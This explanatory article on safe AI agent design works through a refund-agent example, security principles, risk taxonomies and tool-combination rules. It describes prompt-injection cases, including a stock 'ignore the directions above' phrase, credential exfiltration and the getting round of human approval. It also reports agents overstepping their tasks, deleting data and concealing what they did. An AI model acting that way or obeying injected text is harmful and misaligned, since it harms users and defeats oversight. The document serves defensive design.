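# Designing safety into AI agent systems: risks, boundaries and common design mistakes

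## What an AI agent is made of and why its design determines its safety

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, but an agent can query a database, edit a file, send an email or pay out money before anyone has looked at its output. The model's mistakes, and successful attempts to manipulate it, therefore have direct effects. Safe agent design means deciding what an agent can read, do and reach. It draws on machine learning, because developers can train a model to behave better, and on computer security, which has dealt with programs that nobody can fully trust since the early 1970s.

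*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it text, runs its tool calls and holds its state. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or a payment system. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. A well-trained model offers limited protection if the other parts are carelessly designed, because an attacker can still exploit it through an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

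An online shop might set up an agent to handle refunds by reading customer email, looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending replies. A developer who builds it in an afternoon might put few limits on its tools. The lookup tool returns any order, with the buyer's name and address. The refund tool accepts an order number, an amount and an account to pay. The reply tool sends any text to any address. The developer puts the shop's policy in the agent's written instructions: refund only within 30 days of delivery, never refund more than the customer spent, and pass anything odd to a member of staff. Anyone can email the shop, and nobody there reads the emails before the agent does.

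### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The refund agent would follow the same loop. Suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model sees at one step: the shop's instructions, a description of each tool, and the email.
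2. The model generates output from that context. The output is either a final message, which ends the loop, or a tool call, a structured request such as "look up order 4417".
3. The harness carries out the tool call, using the shop's database password.
4. The harness appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The model may now request a refund, then a reply to the customer, until it produces a message with no tool call in it.

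The agent affects the outside world only at step 3. The model produces only text, while the harness has the password and the network connection and can block a call. Any limit that must hold regardless of the model's output therefore has to be enforced at step 3 or downstream of it.

The context also grows as the agent works. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous prompt, and later turns of a conversation include the earlier messages and tool calls. Once the text passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. A wrong conclusion that the model writes down at its second step is still part of its input at the ninth, and so is a sentence that a stranger planted in an email the agent read.

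### One stream of text

Codex labels the items in its context with roles that indicate how much weight their content should have. The roles, in decreasing order of priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Before the model runs, software turns the text into one sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. Commands therefore reach the model in the same sequence as all other text, although training can teach it to favour text under one label over text under another.

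This makes prompt injection possible, where someone hides instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. After Riley Goodside posted a demonstration, Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the directions above and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt.

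The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the website's database runs them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is misleading. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a comparably complete fix.

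Telling the refund agent to ignore instructions in emails would not help much, because a refund request is an instruction in an email, and the agent's job is to follow it. The important distinction is between requests a customer has the authority to make and requests she does not. She may ask for a refund on her own kettle, but not for a stranger's address or for the shop's money to be sent to an account of her choosing.

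### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes this kind of failure in an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

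Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler runs with authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who runs it, and "has no way to keep them apart". A program with legitimate authority becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks that authority induces the program to use it.

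The refund agent is such a deputy. It has the shop's authority over every order but takes requests from people who each have a claim on only one. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that identifies a particular file and authorises the program to write to it. The compiler could then use the user's token for the user's output and its own token for the statistics. David C thinks this can fix conventional deputies but calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises assuming the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to whatever tools the model can call. For the refund agent as first built, that means anyone with an email account might read the shop's customer records and pay themselves the shop's money.

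### Training, prompt text and the surrounding system

A designer can put a safeguard in the model's training, in the prompt, or in the system around the model. These safeguards differ in what they can guarantee.

Training changes what a model tends to do, and models have become much better at resisting injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's 2026 results for Claude Opus 5, in which attackers succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, they succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. These results are good, but they measure how often attacks succeeded and don't guarantee that an attack will fail. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even assuming the scenarios were a fair sample of the attacks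 an agent will meet, which is doubtful because real attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

The rate also depends heavily on where the model runs. VentureBeat reported that all 200 injection attempts against the older Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Added safeguards lowered the rate at 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

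Some attacks are hard to train a model to resist. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences rely on detecting text that conflicts with the user's wishes, and here the user had supplied the text.

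Safeguards in the prompt are the easiest to write and the quickest to change. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, and it found the same for the later Mythos 5.1. But these instructions work only if the model follows them, and they sit in the same context as anything an attacker has managed to put there. In Codex, a message in the prompt tells the model which folders it may write to, while a sandbox, an isolated environment, enforces the limit. According to Bolin, that sandbox covers only the tool Codex provides for running shell commands. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

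A safeguard in the surrounding system can guarantee something because it does not depend on what the model outputs. If the refund software adds up past refunds on an order and rejects any request that would take the total above the purchase price, no email to the agent can get more than that refunded. Anthropic gives the example of credentials that never enter the sandbox, so the agent cannot leak them through a user's carelessness, an attack or a workaround the model finds. But the guarantee covers only what the rule covers. A cap on refunds does not prevent a small refund to someone who doesn't deserve it, so the shop still relies on the model's judgement in those cases.

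### How small error rates accumulate

An agent takes many steps, so a small chance of harmful error at each step can add up to a large chance over the whole task. Let *p* be the chance that any one step contains a harmful error, and assume for now that the steps are independent. The chance that *n* steps all avoid harmful errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

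| Chance of error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If the refund agent takes four steps per email, it reaches 1,000 steps after 250 emails. Making the model ten times more reliable lets the shop handle ten times as many emails at the same overall risk.

Real errors are not independent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of the field by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that a minor error early in a task can cascade into high-impact actions, and the growing context is one way this happens. Errors also share causes. A model that misunderstands the 30-day rule will misapply it to every similar email, and an attacker who finds a wording that works will send it again.

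Measurements also show that repeated injection attempts are not independent. Anthropic puts the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, compared with the 9.5% expected if attempts were independent. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Independent attempts at that rate would have reached 79% by the eighth, but attackers needed about 200. The most likely explanation is that some targets fail almost immediately while others resist no matter how many times the attacker tries.

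So the formula is a rough guide. If each step has a chance *p* of a harmful error, the chance of at least one over *n* steps cannot exceed *n* times *p*, even when errors depend on each other. For 100 steps at 0.1%, that limit is 10%. When errors cluster, the shop might run for months without a problem and then issue three hundred bad refunds in one night.

### Limits built into the structure

A cap enforced in code does not weaken as an agent takes more steps. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the classic account of how to build such a limit. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, and Anderson's panel had to assume that a legitimate user might write hostile programs. The panel proposed a component called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks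 the attempt against a list of what the requesting program may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

Anderson described how one Honeywell machine of the time fell short. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but did not apply this check when the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system could not make up for this, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big to analyse. In an agent, the natural place for a reference monitor is between the tool call and the action. A short piece of code there can meet Anderson's conditions. A second language model that reviews each action may catch many problems, but nobody can analyse it completely.

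*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that security engineers still use. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, including while a system is starting up, recovering or shutting down. Claude Code broke this rule by reading a project's settings file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker could put a command in that file and have it run without the user's consent. Anthropic fixed this by leaving the file unread until the user had agreed to trust the folder.

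Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. It limits the damage from an AI agent in the same way, whether the model makes a mistake or is manipulated. The refund agent doesn't need to see any order except the one in question.

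They also advised designers to list what a system permits and refuse everything else. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly unnoticed. A filter added to a finished agent is usually a list of prohibitions. Suppose the shop worries about refunds to strangers' accounts and adds a check that blocks suspicious account numbers. The model can still request such a refund, and safety depends on the check recognising every bad case. If the developer instead removes the account field from the refund tool, the model can supply only an order number and the payment software returns the money to the original card, so the model cannot request a refund to a different account.

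In *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework*, Huang (2026) calls this approach "secure by construction" and argues that one serious miss can defeat checks added to a trusting design. Anderson had already warned that retrofitted security is unlikely to work. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and likewise traced agents' insecurity to weak isolation, which lets a fault in one part spread to the others. Yet two thirds of those papers dealt with attacks on the model's input, such as prompt injection, and only 4.7% with the action side, such as tool misuse and sandbox escapes.

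Structural limits have bugs of their own, because people have to write them. Anthropic found that the failures were in the parts it had built itself, while its long-established isolation software held up well. Structural limits also stop an agent from handling some legitimate requests. If the refund tool can pay only the original card, a customer who has since closed that account needs a human to help.

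## Listing the ways an agent system can cause harm

A designer has to know what could go wrong before choosing limits. Sorting the possibilities by cause helps, because the same bad outcome can have several causes that need different remedies. Suppose the shop finds that it has paid a refund it didn't owe. A customer may have tricked the agent, the agent may have misread the 30-day rule, or the software may have sent the same payment twice. A filter on incoming email could help only in the first case.

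### Six causes of harm

Outsiders manipulate agents mainly through the content the agents read. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. An attack can also be spread across a session. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on a year of attacks by the company's own testers, describes attackers who plant something early that biases the agent several steps later. A customer might tell the refund agent that a colleague has already agreed to a 60-day return window, discuss the delivery for a while, and then ask for the refund on day 50. None of these messages looks like an attack on its own. Many of the testers' most damaging attacks depended on knowing details of the system's design, which they often got simply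 by asking the agent.

An agent can do as much damage without being attacked. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which summarises new records in the public AI Incident Database, lists a Google agent that reportedly erased a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear a project's cache. An Anthropic agent allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos while organising a desktop, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a similar accident at a rental software firm. In each case the agent could delete far more than its task required. Other errors start with an instruction that leaves out what a person would take for granted. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical agent that is asked to plan a user's day efficiently and cancels a doctor's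 appointment because it counts only work as productive.

Sometimes an agent knowingly exceeds its task. "Knowingly" here means that the agent had the information that should have stopped it, and implies nothing about consciousness. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, which tests frontier models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

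More serious cases followed in 2026. In September, CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was worse than its predecessor in three ways: it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe, and wasn't always honest about what it had done. The same article reports that hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents ended up hacking into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test that summer.

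Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Training an agent to get past obstacles may also teach it to get past those put there on purpose. If the shop told the refund agent to clear its inbox by evening, the agent might pay doubtful claims that it should pass to staff under the policy. Designers also can't assume that the next model will behave better. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks.

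An attacker can also get in through a compromised component or supplier. Microsoft points out that hostile instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads with the rest of its context, can change an agent's behaviour without any change to the code. If the shop used another firm's parcel-tracking tool, an attacker who broke into that firm could add a line telling the agent to include the buyer's full address in every tracking request. Many tools now connect through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and public catalogues of software vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for MCP-related software in 2025. The marketplace for add-ons to OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, contained 336 malicious plugins, including some that posed as trading bots and stole login credentials.

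Parts that are each acceptable on their own can also cause harm when they interact. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with classified data. A check at the end of the process blocks anything labelled above the user's clearance. But the data loses its labels as it passes through several agents, so the check doesn't block it and the user sees the classified material. Testing the agents and the check separately could easily miss this failure, so Ghosh and colleagues assess the risk of the whole system as well as that of its components.

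People can also trust the agent too much. Microsoft's testers got around human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. They wore people down with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to review. Overreliance also causes trouble without an attacker. Bryan and colleagues describe an organisation that hands its bookkeeping to an agent, loses access when the supplier goes out of business, and has nobody left who knows how to produce the accounts. At the shop, an employee who receives an unusual refund request with a tidy summary from the agent may approve it without opening the order.

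### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the top ten risks in various kinds of software. Its list for agents came out in December 2025, and more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners helped develop it, according to OWASP (2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the categories and links most of them to real incidents. The categories describe what goes wrong, so some fall under more than one cause.

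| OWASP category | What happens | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | Outsider |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Outsider or agent error |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked or inherited credentials let the agent act beyond its scope | Outsider or agent error |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component that the agent loads while running | Compromised supplier |
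| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Natural-language input leads the agent to run harmful code | Mainly outsider |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted material changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards | Outsider |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect a group of agents | Outsider |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps and grows in effect | Bad interaction |
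| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A polished explanation leads a person to approve something harmful | Excessive trust |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent pursues its own course and may conceal it | Agent exceeds its task |

Rogue Agents is the hardest category to place. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that it covers how an agent behaves after it diverges from its task, whatever started the divergence. If a prompt injection or a tampered component started it, the designer has two causes to deal with.

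Most of the list describes attacks, and ordinary error has no category of its own. The list covers error mainly under Tool Misuse, which according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes misuse caused by ambiguous prompts or excessive privileges. A refund agent that misapplies the 30-day rule to every customer, with no attacker and no excess permissions, doesn't fit well in any category. A team that used only this list could defend the agent well against attackers but never test whether it follows the shop's policy.

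### Microsoft's taxonomy

Microsoft's taxonomy is longer and covers more kinds of harm. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, built the 2025 version from interviews with practitioners, reviews of existing systems and its own tests. Bryan and colleagues sort 27 failure modes into security failures, in which a system loses its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures, which typically harm users or society. They also separate failures that are novel to agents from those that already exist in other AI systems.

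The safety half contains much that OWASP's agentic list leaves out, including harms that don't require an intruder. In one scenario, an agent manages the calendars of staff around the world. Nobody has told it whose time matters most, so it favours people in the United States and everyone else gets the late-night meetings. Other entries cover hallucination, misinterpreted instructions and unhealthy emotional attachment to an agent.

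In June 2026 Microsoft added seven categories. Several closely match OWASP's, including goal hijacking, supply chain compromise and false claims of authority between agents. Two others are not separate categories in OWASP's list of ten: disclosure of an agent's tools and internal rules, and visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, for example with text too small for a person to read.

The Microsoft taxonomy is weakest on agents that knowingly exceed their task. The 2025 version treats misalignment as an effect of other failures, not as a failure mode. The nearest entries are "excessive agency" and a category for agents that put their objective ahead of users' safety. In an example of the second, a database agent that must add new records runs short of space and deletes the old ones. These entries cover overreach, but not an agent that hides what it did. The 2026 additions don't cover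 concealment either, but OWASP's tenth category does. The two lists are therefore more useful together, although neither can be used to estimate how likely a failure is in a particular system or how much harm it would do there.

### New risks and worse versions of old ones

Bryan and colleagues class 17 of their 27 failure modes, including prompt injection, as existing ones that agents make more serious. Qi and colleagues note that an injection that may produce misleading text in a chatbot can run unauthorised code or leak data in an agent with tools. Similarly, harmful persuasion stays within the conversation in a chat, but an agent can act on it over many steps.

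The new risks depend on features that a chatbot lacks. Bryan and colleagues expect all six of the novel security failures in the 2025 taxonomy to occur in systems with several agents, where an attacker can, for instance, add an impostor with the same name as a trusted agent. Microsoft also counts the agentic supply chain as new, because earlier systems did not take natural-language tool definitions from outside registries. The risk of knowing overreach is partly new, because a chatbot can deceive its user but has no permissions to exceed.

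The refund agent works alone, so most of its risks are old ones that now involve money and customer records. Tests of the model alone can show how easily a stranger's email misleads it, but not what happens next, which depends on the shop's tools. Microsoft advises testing whole systems through complete tasks, because model-only tests will not expose attacks that combine many steps or get around human approval.

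### How often these failures happen

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often agents cause harm. Calculating one would require counts of harmful failures and of the tasks agents attempted, and public sources contain neither.

Incident archives come closest to the first count. Atherton sorted 109 records that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026 and classified seven, about 6%, as failures of agents and workflow software. The largest group, with 22 records, was scams using synthetic media. These proportions partly reflect where people look, since Atherton was searching Balkan news sources for missed cases in those months and found a number of deepfake advertisements, some from 2023 and 2024. Atherton also warns that the archive captures only a fraction of what happens. For example, a company that can quietly restore a deleted table from backup has little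 reason to tell a journalist.

Incident counts and expert opinion can rank the same risks very differently. In August 2026 OWASP updated a separate list, for language model applications in general, and used incident data in the ranking for the first time. ReversingLabs reports that the project gathered 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes counted for roughly 75% of the ranking and incidents for 25%, according to Cyber Security News. Prompt injection came first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation, which needs no attacker, ranked near the top on those counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against injection, so few clear cases reach a public database. This is plausible, but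 the data can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if injection attacks were rare.

The METR catalogue collects examples of agents knowingly overstepping, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. METR took 18 of the 44 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the company's tests of its models, and only three come from OpenAI. The difference between the companies probably reflects what each one publishes more than how its agents behave. METR adds that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

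None of the agents in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case, but someone still has to notice what the logs contain. Zack Korman, who runs the security firm Embroidery, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that OpenAI had all the logs of its agents' break-ins and still did not catch them.

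There is some evidence that incidents are becoming more common. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* summarises a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, which found 698 incidents of scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on X. Reports rose 4.9-fold in the six months to March 2026. The overall rate, just under four in a thousand, is a poor guide to ordinary use because people tend to post conversations that surprised them. The increase may partly reflect wider use of agents and more interest in finding such incidents. Epidemiologists face a similar difficulty when more testing finds more cases, and TIME reports on an effort to adapt disease surveillance methods to AI incidents.

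Evidence from deliberate attacks has a different limitation, which is that skilled testers who are trying to break a system do not resemble its normal users. Microsoft reports that its testers bypassed human approval at "very high frequency", but gives no numbers. The causes of incidents are even harder to establish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked companies to analyse the root causes of incidents, but that the EU had not yet described how.

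The evidence is too weak for the shop to rank its risks by likelihood without guessing. It can judge consequences much better, because they depend mostly on what its tools can do.

### A hazard table for the refund agent

Microsoft recommends asking, for each failure mode, whether it could occur in the system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. A hazard table applies the same method to each tool.

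1. List every tool, with everything its permissions allow. The refund agent's reply tool can send any text to any address, even though the shop wants it only to answer customers.
2. Take the six causes one at a time and write down the most harmful action each could produce through that tool.
3. For each action, write down the consequence, including what would happen if the agent repeated it all night.
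4. Record whether anyone could undo the action, who that would be and how soon they would find out.
5. Name the people who would bear the harm.

The refund agent as first built has three tools, and pairing each with the six causes gives 18 combinations. Some will be empty or trivial. Five of the others might look like this.

| Tool | Cause | Action | Consequence | Reversible? | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
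| Refund | Outsider manipulates the agent | Pays the account that an email names | The shop loses money, repeatedly if the wording works again | Rarely, once the recipient has moved the money | The shop |
| Refund | Sound parts interact badly | The payment service pays but answers late, so the harness sends the request again | The customer receives two refunds | Usually, if the customer agrees to return one | The shop |
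| Order lookup | An attacker compromises the supplier of the order software | The altered tool copies every order it retrieves to the attacker | Buyers' names and addresses leak | No | Buyers, then the shop |
| Reply | Outsider manipulates the agent | Emails one buyer's address to another person | A stranger learns where the buyer lives | No | The buyer |
| Reply | Agent errs | Tells a customer on day 20 that the 30-day limit has passed | The customer goes without money the shop owes | Yes, if someone finds the mistake | The customer |

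The reversibility column gives an initial order for addressing the harms. The two leaks of personal data come before the duplicate refund, even if duplicates turn out to be far more common, because the shop can recover money from an honest customer but cannot undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger. The wrongly refused refund in the last row needs attention because it is hard to detect. Overpayments eventually show up as losses in the shop's accounts, but a wrongly refused refund makes the accounts look slightly better. Unless the customer complains or someone samples the refusals, the agent can keep making that mistake indefinitely.

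## Finding dangerous combinations of access

The hazard table covers each of the shop's tools separately, but some harms require two tools. The agent can email a buyer's address to a stranger through the reply tool only because the lookup tool supplied the address. A review of either tool alone could miss this. To find such paths, a designer can map how text and data move through the system.

### Drawing a data-flow map

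A data-flow map shows where text and data enter a system, where the system stores them and where they leave. Engineers have long drawn these maps for ordinary software, but an agent's map needs more detail because any text that reaches the model can change what the agent does next. *Every Component Passed Review*, a 2026 talk at the TROOPERS security conference, therefore puts an agent's planning, its memory and its messages to other agents in separate zones, and tells designers to examine every hand-off between zones.

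1. List every source of text that reaches the context, including tool results and tool descriptions.
2. List every store, such as databases, files, the agent's memory and logs, and every tool or channel through which data can leave.
3. Beside each item, note who can write to it and who can read from it. Someone who controls a single field of a record counts as a writer.
4. Trace every path from an item that a stranger can write to, ending at an action with consequences or a reader who shouldn't have the data.

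OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends identifying the independent boundary that limits the effect of each path. If a path has no such boundary, only the model's judgement can prevent the stranger from causing the action. The following map shows the refund agent as first built.

| Part | Who can write to it | Who can read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's instructions | The developer | The agent |
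| Customer email | Anyone | The agent |
| Order records | Staff, and buyers who type names, addresses and delivery notes | The agent, for every order |
| Refund tool | The agent | The payment service, which pays any account the agent names |
| Reply tool | The agent | Anyone the agent writes to |
| Logs | The harness, which copies in emails and tool results | Staff, and the logging supplier if there is one |

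Buyers write part of the order records, even though the records look like trusted internal data. Stevens (2026), in *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It*, found the same thing in a company's internal agent that reads support tickets, queries a database and sends email. Customers could write to some of the database fields as well as the tickets, and the agent sent email to those same customers.

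Two paths on the shop's map are especially dangerous. One runs from a stranger's email through the order lookup to the reply tool and can leak personal data. The other runs directly from the email to the refund tool and can lose the shop money without accessing customer records.

### Judging tools one at a time

Stevens observes that each tool usually has an owner and an access review, but often nobody owns the chain they form. The security firm Snyk gives the example of an agent that helps developers diagnose failed software builds. One tool reads build logs, which can contain sensitive data, and another posts the findings as a public comment. Each permission is reasonable for the job, but together they allow the agent to publish sensitive data from the logs.

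*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) shows how little a tool-by-tool review would reveal. The study examined 12,230 tools on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and confirmed, by running them, that 1,062 could take in outside text, read private data or send data out. All but 19 of these had only one of the three abilities, and just two had all three. Yet choosing one tool for each ability gives roughly 37 million possible combinations.

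The researchers assembled ten combinations and ran an injection attack ten times on each, in a coding program set to execute actions automatically. Nine combinations leaked private data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. In a further test that compared models on one combination, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. Those attempts used only three prompts, so an attacker who adapts their prompts might do better against the two models that resisted.

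The official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes risk as a property of the session, not of any single server, because users often connect tools from several suppliers. A tool that searches email may be harmless until the user adds another that can publish text. Suppliers can label their tools, for example as read-only or as reaching outside systems, and software could use these labels to spot dangerous combinations. But a dishonest supplier can mislabel a tool, so the protocol treats the labels as hints. OpenAI advises companies to review capabilities alone and in combination, and to repeat the review when an update adds a new action.

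### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave designers a short test for one kind of dangerous combination. An agent is open to data theft if it has all three of these properties:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data to the attacker.

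An attacker who controls one piece of content that an agent reads can use prompt injection to make the agent fetch private data and send it out. This attack requires the agent to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, so removing any one of these prevents it.

Invariant Labs, a security research group, found all three properties in GitHub's official MCP server, which connects agents to the code-hosting site. Anyone could file an issue (a problem report) in a user's public project. If the user then asked an agent to look at the open issues, a malicious issue could lead the agent to copy material from the user's private projects into a public proposal for a code change. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route for sending data out. Vendors can't do this for users who combine tools with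 these properties themselves.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Google's Chromium browser project has had a similar rule for its programmers since 2019. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, the security team generally refuses any feature that combines untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea to agents. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session, which is a run with one continuous context:

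- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a file, a record or a bank balance. An agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't run autonomously. It needs at least human approval or another reliable check.

The Rule of Two differs from the trifecta mainly by covering harms other than data theft. An email that gets the refund agent to pay a stranger steals no data, so a designer who checked only for the trifecta could overlook it. The Rule of Two covers the payment because the email is untrusted, the payment service is a sensitive system and a refund changes state. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this broader coverage.

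Meta also lets an agent change its pair of properties partway through a session. It might browse the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An attacker's text may still be in its context, but the agent can't send the attacker anything.

### Objections and replies

Two properties can be enough for harm. Meta's original diagram labelled every pair "safe", and Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do damage without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule counts every system that matters as sensitive, so an agent without sensitive access could change things only where no harm would result, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply works if designers classify their systems correctly, but this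 is difficult. For example, they might not classify a company's public comment page as sensitive because it holds no secrets, yet an agent that posts abuse there still does harm.

The other pairs have problems too. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that an agent has to read a document to judge it, so the document can skew the judgement without containing anything that looks like a command. An agent that can only read and report may still mislead the person who acts on its report. An agent that never sees untrusted text can also delete the wrong files by mistake, as the agent that erased a user's drive reportedly did. Meta accepts that its rule doesn't cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges, so meeting the rule is only a minimum requirement.

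A harder objection is that sessions share state. Suppose one session reads web pages and saves notes, while another has access to customer records and email but reads only the saved notes. Each session appears to satisfy the rule, but an attacker's text can pass from a web page into the notes, and from there into the session with the records. McKerchar warns in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security firm Sophos, that a planted memory can take effect every time the agent loads it.

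The usual answer is to treat whatever a session writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted too. This requires software that tracks influence across sessions. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested a new tracker of this kind on 30 scenarios in which influence crossed between sessions or agents. It caught 28, while an earlier tracker caught five. Because every scenario contained such influence, the test did not measure false alarms, which matter because a tracker that marks too much as untrusted would stop the agent from doing legitimate work.

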